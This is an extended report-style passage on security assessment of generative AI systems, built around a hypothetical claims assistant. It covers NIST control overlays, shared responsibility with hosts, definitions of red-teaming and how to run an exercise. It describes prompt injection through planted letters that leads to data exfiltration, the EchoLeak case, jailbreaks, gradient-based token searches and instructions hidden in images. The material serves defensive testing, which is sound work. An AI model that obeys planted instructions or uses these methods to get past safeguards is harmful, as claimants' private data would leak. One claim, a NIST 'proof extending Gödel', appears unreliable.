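Some questions under SI-10 also point to the wrong check. They concern tampering with the platform, the model or the training data, and the suggested answer mentions hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It would reveal that someone had edited a claimant's letter after the mailroom scanned it, but it would not reveal a paragraph the attacker wrote before posting the letter, because the scanned file would be unchanged.

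The agency can make its questions more specific before the interview. The assessor could ask when the filter was last updated, which attacks got past it in the most recent test, and what staff changed afterward. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of continually monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. On that view, a filter's update history matters more than its existence. The assessor could also ask what would stop the claims assistant from emailing bank details if the filter missed the letter and the model followed its instructions. Having no such safeguard would be a finding.

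SAFE-AI has no published track record. The document includes no trial on a working system, so it does not show whether the questions help assessors find more weaknesses. A few entries still contain details from particular projects. One describes a threat to Google's document-reading service, and another refers to forms that pass without a "gatekeeper" at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. Assessors should adapt such entries before using them elsewhere.

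### Whether penetration testing covers the model

Kressel and colleagues assign penetration testing (CA-8) to four threats: backdoors and malware, exploitation of known weaknesses, previously unknown exploits, and attacks on network components. They always place it under the environment and the platform, not the model or the data. The interview questions have the same focus and cover only how often the tests take place and their scope.

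This may matter less than it seems, because attackers usually reach a model through the platform. A tester who feeds planted letters to the claims assistant is therefore testing the model as well. Other controls also partly cover model testing. The assessor asks how the organization tests its models for security concerns under CA-2, the control on assessments, and how it evaluates a model's robustness against adversarial attacks under SI-3.

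A contractor whose agreed scope is the environment and the platform could attack the servers, accounts and web interface, then finish without trying to mislead the model. Placing the robustness question under SI-3, which covers malicious code, does not help much, since many organizations leave that control to the team that runs the antivirus software. A related question under SI-7, on integrity, describes adversarial training, which is a training method, as a way to test a model.

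The row on previously unknown exploits shows the gap most clearly. Its description recommends red-team exercises to discover how a system fails, yet the only control it assigns to the model is tainting. Tainting may help identify a stolen model, but it does not reveal how the model behaves under attack. The list of 100 also omits CA-8(2), the catalogue's enhancement for red-team exercises.

An assessor can close the gap by stating in the assessment plan that the penetration test includes attempts to change the model's behaviour through users' messages and retrieved documents. If the claims system is rated moderate, the agency would first have to choose to have one.

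### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST is building its own extension of the catalogue as a series of overlays. They are an optional starting point, and organizations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

The most detailed public version is an outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January 2026. Its method has three stages. The team first takes the attacks and mitigations listed in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a classification of attacks on AI systems (AI 100-2e2025), and matches them to controls. It then identifies the controls an organization should already have, assuming that the system is rated moderate and the organization has implemented the whole moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the controls to a particular use of AI.

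The overlays assume that an agency's baseline controls are already in place, which avoids much repetition. But an agency that has neglected its baseline could follow every suggestion in an overlay and still lack the underlying safeguards without realizing it. NIST invited comments on this assumption and said it would revisit it.

NIST plans five volumes. NISTIR 8605 will explain the method, and 8605A will cover predictive AI, which estimates outcomes such as when a machine will break down. 8605B will cover the use of generative AI, such as the assistant in the claims system. 8605C will cover AI developers, and 8605D will cover agents, working alone or together.

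The January outline illustrates only the predictive volume. Its two examples are a system that uses sensor readings to schedule repairs and one that screens job applicants' résumés. NIST tailored 11 controls and enhancements for these examples and proposed another 48. Each tailored entry states whether the control is in the moderate baseline, when in the AI system's life it applies, what the organization should already have in place, and which attacks it addresses. Six of the 11 are outside the moderate baseline, so they would be new to most moderate-impact systems. These six include threat modelling by developers and a safeguard against the removal of data.

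NIST proposes new discussion, the explanatory text that accompanies a control, for each of the 11 controls. For one of them, RA-5, which covers vulnerability scanning, it also suggests filling in a blank so that scans happen at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. The wording of the requirements stays the same for all 11. An assessor who works strictly from the requirements might therefore reach the same verdict with or without the overlay, although the discussion would help them find better places to look. The outline leaves room for changes to the wording and for entirely new controls.

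The generative volume has not appeared and seems to be late. NIST first hoped to issue a draft for one use of AI in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target for the first two volumes to the third quarter of that fiscal year, April to June 2026, and planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. As of early December 2026, NIST's web page for the overlays listed no overlay text newer than the January outline.

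That title follows an executive order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Federal agencies now have to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI". NIST renamed the project on October 20, changing its abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS, but kept the same planned uses and did not revise earlier documents. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, and some agencies still write "AI", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). An assessor searching for guidance may need to try both terms.

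The attack classification that the overlays use is also changing. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents, and invited comments until December 18. Because NIST matches controls to numbered attacks, it may have to redo some of the matching before the overlays are final.

### Which predictive entries would fail for generative AI

Some of the predictive entries would also suit assistants, and agencies could use those until 8605B appears. In the entry on least privilege, NIST extends the control to services and AI agents as well as people, and suggests giving each service its own identity instead of a shared account. This suits the claims assistant as written. In the entry on impact analysis, CM-4, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The warning applies at least as strongly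 to an assistant, because adding a sentence to the system prompt can affect every answer.

The entry on detecting unauthorized commands, SI-3(8), would transfer badly to generative AI. NIST advises that software parse incoming data for system-level commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That is sensible for a stream of sensor readings, where any command is out of place, and it would also catch a letter containing operating-system commands. But a paragraph planted to manipulate a model needs no such command, so an agency could follow the advice exactly, mark the control "satisfied" and have almost no protection against prompt injection.

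NIST's better point in the same entry is that even a command that cannot run is worth noticing, because an attacker may be using the system's response to refine the next attempt. An assessor could apply this to the assistant's tool requests by checking whether anyone is notified when conventional software refuses one.

Other entries have to be adapted to protect different data or monitor different behavior. The entry on preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10), focuses on theft of the model's algorithms, data structures and training data. The claims agency is at greater risk from theft of retrieved records, which may never have been part of the training data. For system monitoring, SI-4(2), NIST recommends automated tools that detect when a model's responses fall outside established parameters. Because a summary has no plausible range, unlike a repair forecast, the agency would have to monitor the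 assistant's actions instead, such as the number of claims it opens for each question.

In the entry on quality metrics, SA-15(1), NIST suggests measuring a model's resilience against known types of attack and not deploying a model that misses the organization's target. An agency could set such a target for an assistant, but a good score against last year's attacks would be weak evidence that the assistant can resist reworded versions of them.

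One of the 48 proposed additions, SI-10(5), restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The agency can easily meet this requirement when the input comes from its own sensors. It is harder to meet in the résumé example, because applicants are strangers, and applying it to the claims assistant would mean refusing letters from claimants. The agency could instead follow David C's rule and limit the assistant's privileges while it reads a letter. The additions also include penetration testing, this time without restricting it to the environment and platform, but they too omit red-team exercises.

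### Other schemes an assessor may meet

NIST's Special Publication 800-218A applies to an earlier stage, adapting NIST's guidance on secure software development for organizations that build generative models. It identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security and describes good practices for protecting them. An agency that buys access to a finished model cannot carry out most of those practices, but it can ask whether the vendor did. NIST plans to use the volume for developers to connect the practices to the control catalogue.

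An organization that does not use the federal catalogue can start from the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published in September 2026 by OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. The crosswalk connects 51 vulnerabilities of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO, and to the EU's AI Act. An ISO-certified bank could use it to find the controls that relate to a given vulnerability. A match shows only that two documents deal with the same subject, so the assessor still has to find out whether the control stops the attack.

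The UK instead wrote a separate, voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. It has 13 principles, covers an AI system from design to disposal, and divides duties among roles such as model developer and system operator. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code in April 2025. A separate code can address AI directly, without having to fit prompt injection into controls designed for other problems. But the UK code's principles are much broader than the federal catalogue's controls, so an assessor has to supply more of the detail.

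### Sharing responsibility with a company that hosts the model

All these schemes are harder to apply when an outside company runs the model. In the federal process, a system can inherit a common control, such as the guards at a shared data center, that someone else operates for several systems. But Kressel and colleagues warn that the controls on AI services are typically hybrid, meaning that the host carries out part of each control and the customer carries out the rest. The security plan has to state exactly which parts each is responsible for.

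The division depends on the contract and the product. For the claims assistant it might look like this:

| Control | The host's part | The agency's part | Evidence to request from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Limit which of its staff can read customers' questions | Limit the assistant's account and tools | An independent assessor's findings on staff access |
| Event logging (AU-2) | Record requests to the model | Record retrieved documents and tool requests | A list of recorded events, how long the host keeps them, and how the agency can obtain them |
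| Configuration change control (CM-3) | Manage versions of the model | Manage the system prompt and search settings | Version numbers and a promise of advance notice |
| Input validation (SI-10) | Run any filters built into the service | Check tool requests and decide which documents the assistant may read | What the filters cover, and test results that include the attacks they missed |
| Flaw remediation (SI-2) | Patch the servers and the service | Patch the search software and tools | Repair deadlines and notices of serious flaws |
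| External services (SA-9) | Store data in agreed places | Decide which places are acceptable | The storage locations and who holds the encryption keys |

Even when the host does most of the work, the agency still decides what risks to accept. Only Microsoft could repair the EchoLeak flaw, but each customer had decided what information Copilot could reach. Similarly, the agency can't retrain the claims system's model to resist a planted letter, but it can remove the assistant's permission to send email.

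The division can also leave a gap if each side assumes the other is responsible. A host may describe its filter as protection against prompt injection, and the agency may record input validation as inherited. If the filter inspects only what the caseworker types, neither organization checks the retrieved letters. The assessor can look for these gaps by following one letter through the system and asking, at each step, which organization would stop a malicious instruction in it and what evidence shows that.

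Kressel and colleagues mention several documents that a customer can request. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and an AI bill of materials does the same for an AI system. Model cards and data cards describe how a developer built a model and where its data came from. These documents can reveal an outdated component or an undisclosed supplier, but they don't show how the finished assistant will respond to an attack. Kressel and colleagues also concede that software bills of materials are not widely used. A trusted supplier may also have been compromised without knowing it.

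US agencies can obtain some of this evidence through FedRAMP, the government's program for assessing cloud services. An assessor examines a service once, and many agencies can reuse the results. In August 2025 the program began giving priority to conversational AI services for federal workers. A FedRAMP authorization covers the vendor's service within a defined boundary. The claims agency still has to assess its system prompt, search software, tools and letters, which are outside that boundary unless the vendor supplies them as part of the service.

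A large vendor may refuse to share detailed test results, particularly with a small customer. The agency can ask to read them under a confidentiality agreement, choose another vendor, or limit the assistant's access to compensate for the missing information. If the contract allows it, the agency can also have testers send planted letters through a copy of the claims assistant that has the actual system prompt and tools but invented claimants. The vendor's results cannot replace this test, because the vendor has never tried its model with the agency's documents and permissions.

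## What counts as red-teaming a generative AI system

A vendor may tell a claims agency that it has red-teamed its model without sharing the test results. The vendor could mean that specialists spent two months attacking the whole service, or that a program submitted a list of old jailbreaks overnight. People call both red-teaming, and the best-known definitions are loose enough to allow it.

### What the published definitions require

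NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, drawn from Special Publication 800-218A, defines the practice as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the entry, testers often work with the developers and in a controlled environment. This wording doesn't require anyone to act as an adversary, so a planned check of whether the claims assistant copies dates correctly would qualify.

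NIST's entry includes the sentence that opened the definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but leaves out the next one. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) quotes that omitted sentence, which says that dedicated teams usually do the work using "adversarial methods".

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) defines red-teaming twice. The quick-start pages describe it as simulating adversarial behaviour to find weaknesses in security, safety and trust. The formal definition a few pages later doesn't mention an adversary and adds "performance gaps" to the things to find. This formal definition is more specific than NIST's about what to test, since it covers the model and all the connected software.

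In a contract condition that OWASP quotes, Microsoft requires start-ups that want protection under its Customer Copyright Commitment to run red-team exercises on "security, adversarial scenarios, copyright issues, content abuse and other potential harms". Adversarial scenarios are only one item on this list, which also covers problems that can arise without an attacker, such as a model reproducing copyrighted text for a user who did not want it to.

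Practice was just as varied. Feffer and colleagues examined public reports of six exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some organizers chose experts, some recruited paid crowdworkers or visitors to a hacker conference, and some used language models as the attackers. One exercise focused on national security risks, while others covered anything "harmful". Feffer and colleagues found no consensus on the scope or structure of red-teaming, or on how to judge its success. At a December 2024 workshop held by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods. Some practitioners reject even that, because the term has come to include safety tests with no attacker.

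A security assessment needs a narrower definition of red-teaming, or almost any test will satisfy a requirement to red-team. In AI red-teaming, people or programs act as an adversary with stated goals and means, and try to make a system built on a generative model do something its owner wants to prevent. They choose each new attempt based on the result of the last. This definition excludes some valuable tests, such as checking whether the assistant misleads honest users, and the agency should request those explicitly.

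### How red-teaming differs from neighbouring tests

| Activity | What the tester starts from | Example in the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | A database of known flaws | A program reports that the search software lacks an update |
| Penetration test | A defined system and limited time to break in | A tester exploits the missing update to take over the assistant's account |
| Benchmark evaluation | A fixed set of prompts and a scoring rule | A program submits 500 stored prompts and reports the share that the assistant handled properly |
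| Bug bounty | A company's standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws within a published scope | A stranger reports that a planted letter can make the assistant send an email |
| Content-safety test | A list of content the system should not produce | A reviewer checks whether draft letters insult claimants |
| Red-team exercise | An adversary's goal and means | A team that can only post letters tries to obtain another claimant's bank details |

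Penetration testing is the hardest of these to separate from red-teaming. Testers usually count unauthorized access, stolen data or control over a machine as success. But a planted paragraph that makes the assistant omit a medical report from a summary gives the attacker none of these. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose counting such a result as a penetration. Their definition requires an explicit threat model, a feasible path for the attacker, observable behaviour shaped by the AI model, and a breach of one of the system's operational objectives. Under this definition, an accidental omission of the report is not a penetration.

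A penetration tester who adopted this definition would do most of what others call AI red-teaming. The federal catalogue's older distinction between the two would still apply, because its red-team exercise also tests whether staff notice an attack and respond. Many AI red teams never test that, so an agency that wants this included has to ask for it.

The boundary between red-teaming and benchmarking is also unclear. Automated methods "blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking", according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). A benchmark's fixed prompts let an agency compare two models on equal terms, but they can't be adapted when a model refuses. Many AI red teams also aim for the breadth of a benchmark, whereas a conventional red team can succeed by finding one route to its goal. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main objective of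 these AI red teams as coverage of a system's entire "harm surface".

In a bug bounty, the company decides what counts. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google distinguishes four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its program, and sends reports of harmful content elsewhere. A content-safety test doesn't need an attacker, but it becomes red-teaming if, for example, the tester plants text in one claimant's letter to make the assistant insult another.

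### Three hard cases

Suppose a contractor runs a program that sends the claims assistant 2,000 published jailbreak prompts and counts how many work. The run fits NIST's definition because it is a structured search for flaws. But the program sends the same prompts however the assistant responds, so nobody is acting as an adversary, and the run is a benchmark evaluation rather than red-teaming.

Other automated tests qualify. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design*, a survey of 23 tools, contrasts ready-made tools such as NVIDIA's Garak, which has a fixed threat model, with frameworks such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, for which testers supply their own data and code. Some tools set another AI system against the target. This counts as red-teaming if the attacking system has a goal and means suited to the claims system and rewrites its prompts after each refusal. A person still has to choose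 the goal because, as CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* points out, automation cannot determine which failures to look for. A published list of jailbreaks, for example, is unlikely to include a letter about a benefits claim.

Suppose a virologist asks a vendor's chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily. Asking plainly and checking the answer's accuracy tests the model's capability. Evaluators call this capability elicitation, though CSET warns that people often use that term and "red-teaming" interchangeably. If the chatbot refuses and the virologist disguises the request to get an answer, the virologist is acting as an adversary and testing the guardrail. A weak guardrail matters less if the model cannot provide dangerous information. CSET suggests testing guarded and unguarded versions of the same model, which would help separate the two results. Neither result would help the claims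 agency much in judging whether a letter can extract bank details.

In the last case, a red team finds the agency's access key for the hosted model in a public code repository and uses it to read a log of caseworkers' questions, without ever sending the model a prompt. An agency should count this as AI red-teaming, because a real attacker would use the key and the claimants' privacy would suffer just as much. Allahbakhsh and colleagues likewise include stolen credentials and other conventional routes in their definition. People who think of AI red-teaming as getting a model to produce unwanted outputs would exclude this case.

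However, the stolen key provides no evidence about the model. If the team stops there, the agency still does not know whether a planted letter would work. The rules of engagement can require the team to try planted letters even after it has found an easier route.

### Whether AI red-teaming is a form of cyber red-teaming

The stolen key is the kind of case behind the main dispute about the term. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, call AI red-teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

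1. What defines red-teaming is the emulation of adversaries.
2. Adversaries attack the weakest part of a system, whether or not it involves AI.
3. Most AI systems consist of models inside many layers of ordinary software, and their vulnerabilities often arise from the way these parts depend on one another.
4. A team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, therefore fails to emulate an adversary.
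5. Cyber red teams already have established tools, threat models, rules of engagement and ways to report flaws. They have also adapted to earlier changes, such as cloud computing, so extending their methods should cost less than starting again.

EchoLeak supports the third premise, because the attack needed both a misled model and a faulty list of approved image sources. A team that tested only one of these could have missed the complete attack.

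Sinha and colleagues also set out the opposing view:

1. AI systems differ in kind from other software, and each has its own core set of problems.
2. Applying cybersecurity's procedures to AI would impose the wrong structure on it during a period of rapid change.
3. AI flaws therefore need their own disclosure centers, which pass reports from finders to the companies affected, and bug bounties with their own rules.

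*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) gives this view a practical basis. It finds that the existing disclosure system has no precedent for judging the impact of flaws in machine-learning models, and proposes a separate process and catalogue for them, modelled on those for software. Some practitioners also consider AI red-teaming broader than cyber red-teaming. Gavin Klondike, a panelist quoted in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, calls it "more holistic" because it includes safety and ethics. AI red-teaming does consider a wider range of harms, but cyber red teams can test parts of an organization that prompts don't reach, for example by telephoning the help desk.

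Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, they have the same kinds of vulnerabilities, because attackers ignore the distinction. They add that components that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, and that good controls can make a system secure even when its components are insecure.

This reply is convincing about testing a system that someone wants to attack, but less so about harm without an attacker. When a chatbot gives false legal advice to an honest user, nobody is looking for the weakest path. Sinha and colleagues accept that AI poses social and psychological risks beyond the usual scope of cybersecurity, and they advise red teams to consult psychologists, virologists and other specialists when an exercise includes such risks. A cyber red team that did this would already be doing very different work from what it traditionally does.

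The weakest-path argument also does not settle where people should report the flaws they find. A team could attack the whole system, then report a software flaw to one center and a jailbreak to another. Sinha and colleagues describe a failure of coordination in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. A separate AI center might have passed on the warning, but so might an existing one, such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University. Several of the paper's authors work at the institute that houses CERT, so they may be more inclined to trust the existing system.

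Longpre and colleagues found that the reporting of AI flaws was already fragmented. They compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Researchers often did not know where to report, and if a flaw affected several companies, they had to fill in a form for each. Few AI researchers knew about CERT or similar bodies. A new center could make this worse by adding another form. Longpre and colleagues instead built a shared form, with help from CERT and MITRE, that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. It accepts flaws whether or not they involve malicious intent, so people can report either type without first settling whether AI flaws are different in kind.

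### What the research literature can reveal

Sinha and colleagues also cite a comparison of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming, which shows which stages of an exercise each paper mentions. The comparison comes from an earlier review that several of the same researchers helped write.

| Stage | 99 AI papers | 69 cyber papers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-engagement, such as agreeing on scope and rules | None | Some |
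| Scanning | None | Some |
| Vulnerability analysis | None | Some |
| Exploiting ordinary software | None | Some |
| Exploiting an AI component | All | None |

The split is good evidence that the two groups of researchers publish separately. It is weaker evidence of how companies test their products, because a paper can omit a stage that the team carried out. A researcher who writes up a new jailbreak has little reason to describe a contract, and may not have had a client. Companies have legal and security reasons not to publish their methods, and Feffer and colleagues warn that their six case studies rest only on what companies disclosed.

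How reviewers sort papers can also exaggerate the split. If they classed a paper as AI red-teaming because it attacked a model, then "all" in the bottom row would be true by definition. Cyber papers written before companies widely used generative AI could hardly have included attacks on it. A review of papers could also easily miss EchoLeak, which combined both kinds of exploitation, because it became public through a company's disclosure.

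AI-specific guidance has since moved toward the cyber pattern. In July, NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to OWASP's new red-teaming manual, described a draft with eight phases. The first phases cover planning, scoping and reconnaissance, and later ones cover escalation and repair. The draft shows what its contributors recommend, but most teams may not work that way for some time.

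### CISA's case for ordinary software testing

In November 2024 two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) placed AI red-teaming within a larger practice. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, define it as the third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. Taken literally, this excludes the in-house red teams of AI companies. They treat such evaluation as part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which engineers have used to check software for more than four decades. They then challenge three supposed differences between AI and other software:

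- **Safety.** Ordinary software can also kill. A race condition in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s.
- **Reliability.** Engineers already test software against unfamiliar conditions. A car's automated braking has to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians.
- **Unpredictability.** Conventional programs can also vary from run to run or react wildly to small changes. A flaw found in the NGINX web server in 2021 meant that changing a few bytes of input could give an attacker control of the machine.

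The points about safety and reliability are sound, but the argument about unpredictability is weaker. Spring and Bawa cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property. But it is still possible to prove things about a particular program, and engineers could repair the NGINX flaw once they had found it. They don't have such a proof or a complete repair for prompt injection.

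Spring and Bawa limit their claim to strategy and operations, and accept that the technical details differ. Within those limits, they give the claims agency useful advice: to put AI tests into its existing plans and approvals instead of running a parallel program. This advice is compatible with Sinha and colleagues' position, but it does not define red-teaming. TEVV is meant to establish whether software is fit for its purpose, and many of its tests involve no adversary.

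### Red-teaming before anyone builds the system

Most of this debate concerns systems that already exist. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that testing a finished product misses much of red-teaming's original purpose, which was to challenge a plan before people committed to it. They trace the practice to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US military set up formal red teams to question its planners' assumptions.

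Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to work on an AI system from its inception to its retirement, and to include legal, management and risk staff. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. In the claims agency, it might have asked why an assistant that reads strangers' letters also needs permission to send email. Removing the permission then would mean changing a line in a design document, while removing it after launch could mean changing how every caseworker works.

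Majumdar and colleagues agree with Sinha and colleagues that current red-teaming exercises focus too much on models. But Sinha and colleagues treat emulating adversaries as the defining feature of red-teaming, while Majumdar and colleagues see it as a collaborative way of thinking about failure and consider strictly adversarial exercises too narrow.

The wider meaning of "red-teaming" has a long history, but it overlaps with the design reviews and risk assessments that agencies already carry out under other names. A design review can prevent a serious mistake, but it cannot show how the finished assistant responds to a letter planted by an attacker. An agency that both reviews the design and attacks the finished system should record the two separately, so that an official who reads "red-teamed" in a report knows that someone attacked the system.

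## How a red-team exercise is carried out

An agency that wants its finished claims assistant red-teamed can follow the order of work in OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on October 20, 2026. The manual covers models, applications, agents, and interfaces that accept images or sound, and it keeps the eight phases of the July draft. The table follows NeuralTrust's description of that draft and adds a comparison with penetration testing.

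| Phase | What the team does | Where it departs from a penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sets objectives, gathers the right mix of skills and agrees on rules of engagement | The team may need a benefits specialist or a linguist as well as hackers |
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the system's design, behaviour and defences | Testers can guess which family a model belongs to from the way it refuses requests |
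| Attack surface mapping | Charts every point where someone can reach or influence the system | A document that the system only reads counts as a way in |
| Exploitation | Tries prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned data, copying of the model, and attacks hidden in images or sound | Ordinary wording can do the work of malicious code |
| Persistence | Checks whether a compromise outlasts the session and leads to restricted actions | The attacker's foothold may be a sentence in an agent's memory |
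| Impact assessment | Measures what data got out, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is | A misleading summary can count as damage even if nobody gained access to anything |
| Reporting | Scores the results so that others can reproduce them | One success proves a weakness, but readers also need to know how often the attack works |
| Remediation | Pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it, and adds the attack to later tests | There may be no patch that removes the weakness |

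A penetration tester would recognize most of these phases. The largest differences from a penetration test are in the middle of the exercise, where the team attacks through language, and at the end, where the owner may have to accept the weaknesses the team found. The threat model has no separate phase because a team normally writes it during planning and revises it while mapping the system, when it compares the map with published lists of threats.

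### Eight lessons from Microsoft's products

A procedure on paper says little about which steps matter most in practice. Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by January 2025, and it drew eight lessons from the work:

1. Start from what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model can be harmless as a writing aid and dangerous in a hospital.
2. Simple attacks often work. Attackers seldom need to compute anything from a model's internal numbers if careful wording will do.
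3. Red-teaming is different from safety benchmarking.
4. Automation helps a team cover more of the risks.
5. People remain crucial, especially for judgements that depend on expertise, culture or emotion.
6. Harmful content, such as biased images, is common but hard to measure.
7. Language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones.
8. Nobody ever finishes securing an AI system.

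These lessons come only from Microsoft's experience with its own products, and the company did not compare teams that followed them with teams that did not. They are still useful evidence because the products were so varied. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites Microsoft's experience as support for testing continuously and at several layers of a system.

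### Agreeing on the rules of engagement

The assistant raises some questions that the rules for an ordinary penetration test might not cover.

The red team needs permission before it starts testing. The agency can authorize attacks on its own search software and tools, but not on the servers of the company that hosts the model. The host's terms may also forbid attempts to get past the model's guardrails. Without the host's written consent, the host could suspend the agency's account partway through the exercise.

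The rules should also confine the test to a copy of the system with invented claimants and a mail server that delivers nothing outside the test environment. The copy needs the same model version, system prompt, search settings and permissions as the live system, or the team will be testing something the agency does not use.

Sinha and colleagues advise teams to estimate, before the engagement begins, how much each AI asset matters to the organization's mission and how likely an attacker is to exploit it. For the claims agency, the assistant's access to bank details would probably rank well above its tone. They also recommend limiting testers' exposure to disturbing content and helping them recover from it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did, and found that most of the interviewees'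 companies offered no formal psychological support.

In the same interviews, one outsourced tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The rules can reduce this kind of pressure by naming in advance who may stop the test, listing acceptable grounds, such as damage to a live service, and requiring a written reason. They should also name a contact for testers to call at once if they find a flaw that an attacker might already be using.

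### Writing the threat model

Microsoft's team describes each case in five parts: the system, the actor, the actor's tactics and techniques, the weakness and the impact. For one threat to the claims assistant, the entries might be:

- The system is the assistant with its search software, its email tool and the account they use.
- The actor is a stranger who can post letters to the agency but has no login.
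- The actor plants text in a letter, waits for the agency's reply and rewrites the text if nothing happens.
- The weakness is that the model may follow instructions in a retrieved letter, while the email tool accepts any address.
- The impact is that another claimant's bank details leave the agency.

The test depends on the actor. A dishonest caseworker can question the assistant directly and see every answer within seconds, so the team should allow that attacker hundreds of attempts. The stranger who attacks by post gets feedback only when the agency writes back, and may not get many tries. Microsoft's scheme also covers actors with no bad intent, such as an honest user who receives harmful advice. The claims agency can use the same five headings for those tests, as long as it records them separately from attacks.

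Some organizations replace the threat model with a list of forbidden outputs. One outside expert told Ren and colleagues that he received four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. Such a list makes scoring easy but doesn't specify an attacker or a goal. The claims assistant could pass this kind of test and still email someone's account number to a stranger, because no list of banned words would include that number.

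Even a careful threat model relies on guesses. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that organizers' predictions about how a system will affect the world determine who joins the team and what it looks for. Testers then share the organizers' blind spots. CSET suggests narrowing the problem by closely restricting what a model may do, rather than listing everything it must not do, and using red-teaming to probe the boundary. This suits the claims assistant, which needs only a handful of actions, but would be harder to apply to a general chatbot.

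### How much access to give the testers

Testers can work with four broad levels of access. The public interface shows them only what an ordinary user sees. The system prompt shows them which instructions the developers rely on. The source code and settings show how the search software picks documents and which checks apply to a tool request. The weights, the numerical values inside the model, let testers compute how each small change to an input would affect the output.

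With access to the model's weights, the team can run a search that is impossible by hand. The team chooses a response it wants, and a program looks for added text that makes the response more probable, replacing one token at a time and keeping the changes that help. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that he used algorithms of this type when he had access to a model's internals. Otherwise, he used methods that estimate a good search direction from the model's outputs alone, which generally take more queries.

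The claims agency probably cannot obtain the weights of a hosted model, but Microsoft's lesson about simple attacks suggests that it can learn a great deal without them. It can give the testers the system prompt, code and settings. This makes the test less like an outsider's attack, but it saves testers days of guessing, and a patient attacker may eventually learn the same things. To avoid overstating what an outsider could do, the team can repeat its best attacks with only an outsider's access and record which ones still work.

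Inside knowledge also has a drawback. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to choose attacks suggested by the training, and so run into defences the developers have already built. In another case, a manager told testers to use their imagination and skip any method already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. That is poor advice for a security test, because real attackers reuse old methods for as long as they work, and the team should check whether flaws that engineers assume are fixed really are. A team could give some members full access and others only an outsider's access, then let them compare notes halfway through.

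All testers also need access to a full log of what the system retrieved, which tools it called and what those tools returned. An attacker would not have this log, but without it the team often cannot tell why an attack failed.

### Mapping the ways in and the actions out

Most exercises examine a model in isolation, according to CSET, so the team needs to map the whole system. The team can start by recording everything the model receives when a caseworker asks one question, then trace each passage back to its author.

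In the claims system, the trace would lead to the developers' system prompt, the caseworker's question, scanned letters, medical forms, notes by other staff and the results of earlier tool calls. Less obvious sources include the file name of a scanned letter, which the sender may have chosen, and the error message from a failed search, which may repeat part of the text that caused the error. If the assistant keeps notes between conversations, these are another source.

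The second half of the map lists what the system can do, including the assistant's tools, such as sending email or changing an appointment, and effects that people don't usually think of as tools, such as displaying an image, which is how data left the system in EchoLeak. With eight sources of text and six actions, the team has 48 combinations. It can start with those that connect a source outsiders control to an irreversible action.

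One of Microsoft's cases shows why the map should record the form in which each input arrives. The team tested a model that answers questions about pictures. It usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when testers put the instructions on an image. Its developers had evidently trained it better against typed instructions than against those in images. The claims agency accepts scanned letters, so testers should try both a typed attachment and a photograph of a page.

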